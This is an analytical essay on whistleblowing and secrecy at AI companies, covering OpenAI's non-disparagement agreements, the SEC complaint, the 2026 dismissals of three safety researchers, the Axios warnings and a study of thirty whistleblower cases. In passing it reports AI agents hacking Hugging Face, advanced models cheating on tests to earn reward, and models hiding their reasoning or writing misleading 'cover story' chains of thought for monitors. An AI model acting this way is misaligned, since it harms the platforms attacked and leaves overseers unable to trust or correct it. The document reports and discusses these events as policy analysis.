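Askell's experience answers only part of the objection, since raising a concern in a meeting is very different from publishing what was said there. But the proposal asks employees to try other routes first, so "carte blanche" is an unfair description. The signatories also had a good reason to allow public disclosure as a last resort. If a company can punish every public disclosure, it has little incentive to build an internal process that works. Under their proposal, it could keep its secrets by building one.

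Employees would decide for themselves whether a process was adequate or had failed, which is the proposal's weak point. A researcher who loses an argument may sincerely believe that nobody listened. Going to the board is not always safe either. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI dismissed him partly for sending the board a memo about security. A regulator with the power to investigate would help with both problems, because it could examine the evidence and tell employees if they were wrong.

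Zvi thought the last principle went too far, and that employees who saw a grave enough danger should disclose it anyway and accept the consequences. But he thought companies should at least promise not to sue or blacklist them. That is a sensible compromise, since a company can't be expected to keep sharing secrets with someone who has published them, but it doesn't need to bankrupt that person. The signatories explicitly protected trade secrets but did not mention the privacy of colleagues or users, so a disclosure could follow all four principles and still expose a junior engineer.

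### Were the warnings too vague?

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticized the signatories for offering few details. In the *New York Times* article that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed so thin.

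The specific complaint was well founded. Microsoft later reversed its denial, according to a letter to Altman from Senator Warren's office (2024). The model had been part of a test in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board approved it. A company's denial should therefore not settle the matter, although one accurate allegation does not prove that OpenAI was reckless.

The criticism also misses the purpose of the letter. Neel Nanda, who signed it while working at Google DeepMind, said he had nothing in particular to warn about at his current or former employer but wanted employees to have the right. People can support such a right without having any wrongdoing to report. But people who say a company is racing recklessly, as Kokotajlo also did, are making a factual claim, and readers can reasonably give it less weight until they see evidence.

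### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 a more precise accusation became public. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reported that a lawyer for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede anyone from telling the agency about possible violations of securities law. Senator Warren's office lists four alleged defects:

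- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- They had to keep the agreements confidential even though the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- They had to give up the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

If the allegations are true, these terms were worse than the ban on public criticism, because they left a worried employee to choose between silence and a much riskier disclosure. OpenAI said it had never tried to block reports to regulators, according to Transformer. AIWI found no public record of whether the SEC acted.

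The complaint attracted attention in Congress. Grassley (2024) told Altman he was concerned that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures, which the law forbids punishing. OpenAI told another group of senators that it had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024 and had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees. Senator Warren's office asked in its letter how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether anyone had suffered for making one. Those are the right questions, because a hotline can't protect employees if they don't trust it enough to use it.

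### A list of people who might have signed

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which the researcher Adam Scholl co-wrote, listed former OpenAI staff and estimated that more than 500 might have signed the agreements. Only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them from the agreements. The post also named several people who then held senior positions in AI policy or safety testing, including at government institutes.

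There was a serious reason for naming them. Someone who evaluates or regulates AI companies should be able to criticise all of them, and the public should know if that person has promised not to criticise one. The secrecy clause prevented those named from disclosing this conflict of interest themselves. One commenter pointed out that an official could not expect outsiders to trust that the agreement had never influenced them, even if this were true.

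The title refers to warrant canaries, statements in which a company says that it has never received a secret government order for its customers' data. If it receives one, it takes the statement down so that customers can infer what happened. The post adapted the idea by inviting anyone free of the agreement to say so, which would make the others' silence more conspicuous as more people spoke up.

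Silence is poor evidence that a particular former employee is still bound. Suppose that 500 people had signed, OpenAI had released 450 of them, and five of those had said so publicly. Of the 495 who stayed silent, 50 would still be bound, or about 10.1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before anyone spoke. Piper, who had spoken to many former employees, commented that OpenAI had released most people and that it was unsurprising that few had announced it. The authors replied that they would expect people in policy and testing roles to clear up the matter. That is a fair point, but such people may also avoid public arguments about companies they have to assess.

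The post was wrong about several of the people it named. Four of the nine senior people it gave as examples were eventually removed. Three said they had never signed, and OpenAI had recently released the fourth, Barnes. The post had said only that people on the list may have signed, and it was corrected promptly, but a reader of the first version might still remember the names. It would have been better to write to each person privately first and allow time for a reply.

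Another commenter called it unfair to accuse any individual of a serious breach of trust without clear evidence that the agreement had affected their decisions or statements. The authors asked how anyone could obtain such evidence, since someone bound to silence looks the same as someone with no complaints. That difficulty is real and justifies asking everyone in such a job to declare their obligations, but it doesn't justify suspecting those who don't volunteer them. An employer could have asked privately.

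The case for naming the executives was much stronger. Vox had their signatures on the documents that did the harm, whereas the list showed only where people used to work. The agreements had also wronged anyone on the list who had signed one. An outsider can usually expose a system of silence by naming its designers and giving only the number of people subject to it, and here the estimate of 500 would have been just as striking without the names.

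### Whistleblowing policies since 2024

Other companies reviewed their contracts after the OpenAI story. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June. He said that people who had already signed a non-disparagement agreement were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it.

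OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. According to AIWI, the policy describes how employees can raise concerns, prohibits retaliation and states their right to report to government agencies such as the SEC. AIWI still found serious weaknesses. The protection from retaliation may be a voluntary promise that an employee could not enforce in court. The company might also be able to withhold its investigations from a court as confidential legal advice, which would make it harder for a dismissed employee to prove what had happened. It was also unclear how independent the reporting channel was of the company's lawyers and executives.

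In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign for AI companies to publish their policies. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Transformer reported late that year that Anthropic was about to publish its policy, and that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had not responded to questions about theirs. The table shows the position in January 2026, according to AIWI. The scores come from the AI Safety Index, which rates AI companies, and measure how clearly each company says that its secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing.

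| Company | Full whistleblowing policy published? | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 |
| Anthropic | No, but it had shared details and promised to publish | 10 |
| Google | No | 7 |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | No | 0 |

A zero means the company has disclosed no such protection, so its employees might still have some that outsiders can't see. But secrecy defeats much of the purpose of a policy, because someone deciding whether to report a danger needs to know the rules beforehand, and asking for a copy could arouse suspicion.

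Publishing a policy is also easier than showing how it works in practice. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them, which OpenAI had not committed to doing by late 2025. A low number could mean that a company has few problems or that its staff are afraid to report them. The figures would still be far more useful than a promise, especially if they included how many people who made reports were still at the company a year later.

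Companies have been less keen on protections they could not withdraw. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they might expose trade secrets, although Anthropic later supported California's law. No major developer seems to have accepted the last principle in the 2024 letter. Former OpenAI employees can now criticise the company without losing their equity, and OpenAI has assured current employees in writing that they may go to a government agency. It has given no such assurance to employees who give confidential evidence to a reporter after trying both the company and the agency without success.

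## OpenAI's 2026 dismissals and the anonymous warnings that followed

OpenAI's written assurance about government agencies left unclear what employees could tell the outside safety organisations that some of them dealt with in their jobs. On 1 October 2026 the company confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they were doing their jobs and that the company's reasons don't add up.

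Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, the third-party evaluator, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company. OpenAI also let researchers from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, look at its internal records.

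### OpenAI's account

In its first statement, OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation, but as Riley noted, OpenAI did not say what kind of information it was.

The researchers published an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

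Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct but did not link it to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. According to NPR's paraphrase in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said the three fired employees had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group. This wording suggests that some of the alleged mishandling did involve the evaluators.

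The company also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI was entitled to release its own memo, so this was not a leak. But the dispute is uneven, because the company can publish the internal documents that help its case and keep the rest confidential.

Later in October, it emerged that OpenAI had reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. This is weak evidence of a leak. People who work on security often use such settings for innocent reasons, and OpenAI had itself invited Redwood to examine its records. But someone passing on secrets might use them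 too, and neither side can now show what the missing messages contained.

### The researchers' replies

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three groups that oversee safety at the company. The table combines the letter with what each writer posted on X.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still developing |
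| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any. He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and coordinated with board members and senior executives |

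The three also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's model designs to The Information, a technology news site. They say there are rumours inside the company that they shared a board-level memo, and that nobody ever accused them of this directly.

Some of these claims would be easy to check. If Wang asked the IT department to remove her access, there should be a record of the request, and the executive would know whether she admitted opening the email. OpenAI could confirm or deny both claims without revealing what the email contained. The executives and board members Balesni says he worked with could say whether they knew what he was doing. Korbak's case is harder to check because it depends on what he told METR and what he had permission to tell it.

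Both sides agree that Korbak dealt with METR on OpenAI's behalf. They also agree on the letter's recommendations that OpenAI should keep its promises to outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety staff talk openly with other safety researchers. They disagree about whether the three broke any policy, whether the policies were clear, and whether the stated reasons for the dismissals were the real ones. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

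OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the recipients or the policies involved. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November.

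An employer has decent reasons not to publish a personnel file, and the details of a leak may be secret, but neither justifies withholding a written explanation from the person it dismisses. Bok argues that whistleblowers owe fairness to the people they accuse, and the same should apply to a company that publicly accuses its former employees of misconduct. Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns, which would let them answer the actual charge instead of the rumours.

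This evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI's claim that the dismissals were not about safety concerns may be true in a narrow sense, since someone can break a sensible rule while doing valuable safety work. But a company that wanted to get rid of outspoken researchers could find a rule they had broken, especially if its rules were vague.

### Is telling an evaluator a leak?

A leak is an unauthorised release, so whether a disclosure counts as one depends on what OpenAI had authorised. Suppose METR asks why the company's monitoring failed to stop the agents, and its contact at OpenAI sends the relevant logs. That is clearly part of the contact's job. METR then asks whether the next model has the same weakness, and the contact says yes. If the contact was authorised to discuss only the break-in, this answer about an unreleased product would be a leak, even though a competent investigator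 would obviously ask the question.

Even if the answer is a leak, it is much less harmful than the same answer given to a newspaper, because an evaluator depends on developers for access and so has a strong reason to keep their secrets. A company might therefore respond to a first mistake of this kind by clarifying the rules, and reserve dismissal for someone who ignored them or caused serious harm.

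The House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the three say they shared with METR only what their jobs allowed, and they don't claim to have secretly reported wrongdoing. If their account is right, they were neither leakers nor whistleblowers. This may matter legally, since laws that protect whistleblowers usually cover particular kinds of report. Dismissing them could still discourage whistleblowing, because colleagues who saw them punished for ordinary conversations would be unlikely to risk a more serious disclosure.

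In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) accuse OpenAI of hypocrisy. On 12 September, Sam Altman had said that giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees was "a great idea". Later that month OpenAI signed an accord with the White House committing it to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and the dismissals came two days afterwards. The timing is suggestive but proves little, since the company's investigation may have begun well before the accord. A promise of access also doesn't mean that any employee may decide what an evaluator sees.

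Still, the promise will make OpenAI's position harder to defend. If outside evaluators really have employee-like access, telling one of them about a problem will be much like telling a colleague on another team. The company will need to explain which subjects are off limits with evaluators and why.

There is also a good reason to let staff speak to evaluators fairly freely. According to the House Democrats, who cited the *New York Times*, two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives' answer was that slowing the tests down would delay the models' release. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar. If this account is accurate, employees had already tried raising their concerns internally. De George would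 want them to go as far as the board before going public, but speaking to an evaluator that the company has already let in is far less drastic than going to the press.

### Rules written during an incident

Korbak and his co-signatories describe the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and say that "internal policies were being developed in real time". OpenAI says its policies were clear. Both could be right, because a general ban on sharing confidential information may be clear even if nobody has yet decided how it applies to an evaluator whom the company has asked to look at it.

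A company must be able to set limits in an emergency, and it can't wait for a perfect policy before it lets investigators in. But it should not punish someone under a rule it wrote afterwards. Korbak and colleagues worry about this, saying that conduct that was normal in September had become grounds for dismissal by October. OpenAI's statement that there were several violations doesn't fully answer this concern, because someone who misunderstands an unclear rule may well break it several times.

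It also matters who sets the limits. METR was investigating OpenAI, so the company had an interest in setting them narrowly. An employee who set them alone might be too generous, wanting the evaluator's trust and perhaps not knowing why another team regards a detail as sensitive. It would be better for the company and the evaluator to agree on the scope in writing at the start, and to name someone outside the investigated team who could settle doubtful cases within a day. That person could tell the employee to stop before anyone had to consider dismissal.

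Balesni says he did something close to this when he kept his managers informed. If they approved what he shared, OpenAI should direct any complaint at least partly at them. If he gave them only a vague description, their support means much less. The public doesn't know which of these happened, and it is one of the most important facts in the dispute.

### Removing the sensitive details

Balesni also says that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Delmas expects this precaution of anyone who discloses a secret, and it probably reduced the risk of harm. But redaction alone does not make a disclosure authorised, because an employee may still have no permission to share the rest of a confidential report.

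Writers are also poor judges of what their own documents still reveal after redaction. If two companies were discussing a ban on a certain model design and one asked for an exception, a researcher could remove every technical detail from the request, but an expert at the other company would still guess what the first was building. Someone who knows the subject but did not write the document is more likely to notice this.

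In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cites a report that the firings followed an internal power struggle, and that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman.

In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a document on safety and security measures, removed the sensitive information, and shared it with some outside researchers. He called such sharing "totally normal" at OpenAI at the time. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner answered that OpenAI had already published a similar timetable.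 If the document revealed nothing else, it is hard to see how sharing it could have harmed anyone.

### How similar was the 2024 case?

In both cases OpenAI dismissed safety researchers for mishandling information, and the researchers replied that they had followed the company's usual practice and removed anything sensitive. These similarities prove little, because a company with many secrets will sometimes have to dismiss people who really did leak them, and most people dismissed for leaking will say they did nothing unusual.

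The main difference is that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly that an internal warning had counted against him. He had written a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or important technical secrets. He first showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership, then sent it to a couple of board members after a major security incident a few weeks later. Human resources then gave him a formal warning. He says that when OpenAI dismissed him months later, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired and not just warned again.

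If that is true, Aschenbrenner's dismissal is a much clearer case of retaliation than the dismissals of 2026. He went to the board, which De George, Bok, and Ceva and Bocchiola would all prefer to going to a newspaper. Zvi points out that one could say he was fired for going outside the chain of command, or that he was punished for whistleblowing. The second description seems better, since a board cannot do its job if it hears only what managers want it to hear.

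It is also odd that Aschenbrenner was accused of leaking when he had been urging the company to guard its secrets more carefully. He might still have been careless, but he took the danger seriously. He says a company lawyer asked about his loyalty, and he was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return after the board removed him. OpenAI did not answer Transformer's request for comment, so almost everything known about the warning and the memo comes from Aschenbrenner.

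The three researchers dismissed in 2026 have given no comparable evidence that OpenAI punished them for a particular safety warning. Wang says the message to remaining staff is that they could be next if they raise concerns or work closely with outsiders. Staff may have understood the dismissals that way even if she is wrong about why they happened. A written explanation to the three and clear rules for everyone else would reduce that fear, whichever account is true.

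### The leak about model designs

On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concern that newer designs like it make models harder to monitor. Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and researchers or other models can read this "chain of thought" for signs of cheating or deception. If a model does more of its reasoning internally, in a form people cannot read, monitors have less to examine.

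Before joining OpenAI, all three researchers had started a position paper on this problem with people from across the industry, and Balesni had since been trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. They say they had no reason to leak the story, since it undermined this work.

They do not explain how, but there are several plausible ways. Companies that are negotiating limits have to tell each other something about their plans, and they will say less if they expect it to reach the press. A report that a rival has a powerful new technique may also encourage other companies to copy it, which would be an example of Bostrom's idea hazard. A company that has just been embarrassed may not want to make further promises on the same subject.

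The leak could also have done some good. Customers and lawmakers have an interest in knowing that a new model is harder to supervise, and public pressure might make companies more willing to accept limits. But at least part of this information would have come out anyway. According to Koch, OpenAI acknowledges in its paper on GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor. The leak therefore helped mostly by informing people earlier, whereas technical details could help competitors for much longer.

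The researchers' argument doesn't prove they weren't the source, because people sometimes leak things that damage their own cause when they expect the leak to help it. But their published work makes their denial plausible, and OpenAI has not publicly accused them of this leak.

The case makes De George's last condition, strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm, look more useful than Davis allowed. It may be too strict as a test of obligation, but it is sensible to consider before leaking about a problem that colleagues are already trying to solve. However, a source may not know about confidential negotiations on another team, and asking around would attract attention. Taking the same concern to an evaluator or the board would be less likely to wreck those negotiations.

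An anonymous leak can also harm colleagues who had nothing to do with it. Few people would have known about the design, and safety researchers who had objected to it would be obvious suspects. The source couldn't clear them without confessing.

### The November warnings

On 24 November, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. There was also debate about keeping future models for internal use only.

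The sources said that developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and that more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. They also said that the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" chains of thought for the people monitoring them. Researchers with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits first.

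OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company denied the employees' main claims in its reply. Anthropic's point about internal models is also a fair criticism of keeping dangerous models in-house, since a model that nobody can control might do damage before any customer uses it.

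Some of what the sources said has support from people who gave their names, or from public events:

| Claim | Public support | What readers cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The companies have much stronger models than they have released | An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis | How much stronger they are at dangerous tasks |
| Control is falling behind capability | Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe | Which controls have failed, and how badly |
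| Advanced models hide their reasoning | OpenAI acknowledges that the released Astra model is harder to monitor | Which unreleased models do this, how often and in which tests |
| Many employees oppose release | More than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies signed a petition in July supporting a slowdown | How many hold this view about the current models |
| Executives may choose profits over safety | Very little | What the executives have decided, and why |

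Readers can therefore be fairly confident about the general picture without relying much on the anonymous sources. But they have to take the third claim largely on trust, and it is probably the most important, because a model that gives misleading reasoning in one test out of ten thousand poses a very different problem from one that does it in half of them.

Two dozen is a large number of sources, but it matters how they know what they say. If six people heard about a failed test at the same meeting, they can confirm that someone described it there, but they provide only one account of the test itself. Axios also spoke to people outside the companies. Worried employees are more likely than others to talk to a reporter, so the sources can't show what share of the staff agrees with them.

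### Testimony without documents

The sources' anonymity protects them from dismissal. The lack of documents also protects other people. A leaked test report might identify a junior employee who ran a failed test, reproduce a user's conversation or explain how a model evaded its monitors, but this report does none of these things. Anonymous testimony is also less likely to reveal a trade secret, because a source can describe a danger in general terms.

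A warning without specifics also lets the companies answer in general terms. When Reuters obtained Meta's chatbot rules, Meta had to say whether the document was real and whether it still allowed the passages about children. Nobody can ask Anthropic a comparable question about an unnamed model in an unspecified test. The report's criticism of executives is also hard to answer. Printing it seems fair, since the executives run the companies and have press offices, but readers should treat it as the opinion of some of their employees.

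Some insiders have given their names. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly criticised its safety practices, and how several colleagues who still worked there then endorsed his concerns. The best AI researchers are so scarce that they have a lot of leverage over their employers, and companies have let them argue about AI freely online. Contractors and junior engineers don't have that leverage. Curi took the October dismissals as a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only limited dissent, but that interpretation assumes an answer to the question that OpenAI and the three researchers dispute.

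The dismissals may not be why people spoke to Axios anonymously in November. They were describing confidential models and might have wanted anonymity even if OpenAI had never dismissed anyone. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July petition, but signing it revealed only their opinion.

Reporters could make this kind of testimony more useful by saying how many sources had seen a failed test themselves, how many had only heard about one, and whether the claim about hidden reasoning applied to both companies. The risk to sources would be small, because with so many of them these details would rarely identify anyone.

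Evaluators could do more to corroborate anonymous accounts. METR has already corroborated one, the 2025 story about OpenAI's shortened safety tests. An evaluator with access to the unreleased models could measure how often they hide their reasoning and publish the rate without the prompts or the names of the staff who ran the tests. It would need employees willing to tell it which models and tests to look at, and after October those employees would want written rules for doing so.

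## What thirty earlier whistleblower cases show

An employee deciding whether to talk to an evaluator, a regulator or a reporter would want to know what usually happens to people who do. Beri and Baker (2026) studied this question in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, using older cases from many industries. They wanted to help governments design an office that would receive and investigate reports about AI companies and reward or protect whistleblowers.

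### The thirty cases

Beri and Baker picked their cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Nearly three-quarters are American, and three concern the NSA. The researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, then filled in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the organisation, the wrongdoing, and how and why the person reported it.

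Some answers were impossible to find, so many results are ranges. For example, at least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation and three cases were unclear, so the rate is between 57 and 67 per cent.

| Question | Number of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| What motivated the whistleblower? | Moral reasons in at least 26, a grudge in at least 10, money in 8 |
| Who received the first report? | Someone inside the organisation in 15, someone outside in 15 |
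| Who received the last report? | Someone outside in at least 25 |
| Did they seek anonymity? | 4 did, and 2 of them later lost it |
| Did they suffer retaliation? | 17 to 20 did, including 6 to 9 whose employers unjustly dismissed them and at least 4 who received death threats |
| Could they have earned a reward? | Only 4 used a legal process that might have paid them |
| What happened to their careers? | Harm in 13 to 17, benefit in 5 to 9, little or no effect in 7 to 12 |
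| Had they taken part in the wrongdoing? | 6 to 10 had |

The last row fits poorly with Davis's theory, which bases the duty to blow the whistle on the employee's own part in the wrongdoing. At most a third of these people were complicit, so the theory does not easily explain why most of the others felt they had to speak.

The figure for moral motives may be too high, because whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts of each case. They also cite a study of people who had sued drug companies under a law that entitled them to a share of the money recovered. Those people still gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons, though these motives were also self-reported.

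At least a third of these well-known whistleblowers had a grudge, and they were still reporting real wrongdoing. A source's resentment is therefore a poor reason to ignore their evidence. But the dataset can't show whether people with grudges make more false accusations, because it contains none.

### Which recommendations follow from the counts

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. Some depend heavily on the 30 cases and others hardly at all.

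| Recommendation | Support from the 30 cases | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of any fine | Weak, since few could have earned a reward | Experiments and economic theory |
| 2. Set fines high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law | None | Economic theory |
| 3. Ban retaliation | Strong: at least 17 suffered it and at least 13 had feared it | Existing law in finance |
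| 4. Offer witness protection after threats of violence | Fairly strong: at least 4 received death threats | Little |
| 5. Accept anonymous reports | Weak, since only 4 sought anonymity | An employer cannot easily punish someone it cannot identify |
| 6. Secure the office's computers | None | Common sense |
| 7. Give the office enough staff and money | Indirect: at least 12 had doubted that anyone would act | The SEC has had 30 to 50 people handling tens of thousands of tips a year |
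| 8. Publicise the office | None | Similar offices in finance started slowly |
| 9. Build trust that reports will lead to action | Strong: the same 12 or more doubters | Judgement about what would build trust |
| 10. Advise people who are unsure whether to report | An impression that many were distressed | Half of the 26 people in the drug-company study had stress-related health problems |

Even strong counts show only that a problem exists, not that the proposed remedy would solve it. American law has banned retaliation against most federal employees since 1978, so some of the retaliation in these cases may have happened despite a ban.

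Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers might need more than the 10 to 30 per cent of a fine that the SEC pays, because they may be giving up very well-paid careers. This recommendation is a judgement, though a defensible one. At 30 per cent, the fine would have to reach nearly $7 million to replace the $2 million that Kokotajlo stood to lose. A larger problem is that there is no fine to share when the company has broken no law, as is the case for many people who have spoken about AI companies. Regulators can also become less generous. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that SEC awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year.

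A survey of AI insiders provides better evidence for an advice service. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, about half the respondents doubted that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, and more than 90 per cent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. None was confident that regulators would understand their concerns, so an office for AI would have to hire people who could.

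### AIWI's named and anonymous cases

AIWI's *AI and tech whistleblowers stories*, published in March 2026, is a smaller collection but closer to the subject. AIWI identified more than 70 cases and has published 22, of which six are about people who gave their names. Haugen, Jones and Kokotajlo are three of them. The others are:

- Jack Poulson, who spent about a month asking Google to explain a censored search engine it was secretly building for China, then resigned and campaigned against it.
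- Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over research on the risks of large language models. Her manager had approved the work before executives blocked its publication.
- Lukasz Krupski, a Tesla service engineer in Norway, who reported safety problems to the company, then to American regulators, and finally to the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*.

AIWI says that internal reporting is usually the first step, and its summaries show this in four of the six cases. It also says that every case had an impact on the company. That result was almost inevitable, since AIWI counts public scrutiny as an impact and these cases are in the collection because they became public.

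Some of AIWI's larger claims also give whistleblowers too much credit. It says that Haugen's testimony "directly shaped" the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government had published a draft of the Online Safety Act in May 2021, months before Haugen went public. She may well have strengthened both laws, but she did not start either. Krupski's reports may have contributed to Tesla's recall of two million vehicles in December 2023, but the American safety regulator had begun the investigation that led to the recall before he contacted it. AIWI is more careful about Kokotajlo, and says that his direct effect on legislation is unknown.

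AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers and asks readers to pass these stories to people inside AI companies. Kokotajlo belongs to its campaign for published whistleblowing policies. AIWI invited the whistleblowers to review their own case studies but did not contact the companies. That matters in Gebru's case because she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Beri and Baker thank Koch, AIWI's founder, for his feedback, so their project is not entirely separate from AIWI's.

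To its credit, AIWI reports the hardship whistleblowers can face. Krupski won two court cases against Tesla and received about £10,000, but AIWI's *Lukasz Krupski* says he is unemployed and raising money from the public to live on. Others did much better. Three of the six founded organisations, and Jones still works at Microsoft.

The other 16 cases are the anonymous disclosures of 2025 and 2026. Most of them became public through the press, but that was almost guaranteed because AIWI compiled this log from published reports.

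Not all 16 entries are clearly cases of whistleblowing. The entry on OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics relies largely on the leaders of the non-profits that received them, who gave their names and did not work for OpenAI. Another entry covers Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. According to AIWI, the six sources for that entry included senior officials, who may have been trying to pressure Anthropic. The summary also undercounts the entries for OpenAI and xAI by one each.

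AIWI points out that these anonymous disclosures outnumber the named cases it documented over nearly a decade. But it has published only some of the cases it found, and people have continued to come forward by name. The Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York City Council in October that AI companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes". Beri and Baker's cases are almost all named because famous whistleblowers usually are, and AIWI's log is anonymous by design, so neither shows what share of AI employees would choose anonymity.

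### How a list of famous cases inflates success

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people whose reports eventually succeeded. Using it to estimate the chance of success would therefore give 100 per cent, whatever the true figure.

A list that includes a few failures can mislead almost as badly. Board Agenda's *Half of whistleblowers sacked or resign* (2015) reports that a British advice line contacted whistleblowers six months after they raised a concern and found that 52 per cent of reports had met with no action. Suppose that 10,000 employees report wrongdoing and, in line with this figure, 4,800 succeed and 5,200 fail. If one success in ten becomes well known but only one failure in a hundred, a list of the well-known cases would contain 480 successes and 52 failures, and the success rate would appear to be 90 per cent instead of 48.

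The distortion is worse when success is rare. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 succeeded, the list would contain 100 successes and 90 failures, so a true success rate of 10 per cent would appear to be 53 per cent. In both examples, a success is ten times as likely as a failure to get onto the list, so the list multiplies the odds of success by ten.

The true success rate for AI insiders is unknown. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, about one for every 530 tips. That ratio far understates the success rate, since many tips are worthless and a good one can take years to produce a fine. But an employee who has read only about Haugen probably overestimates their chance of success.

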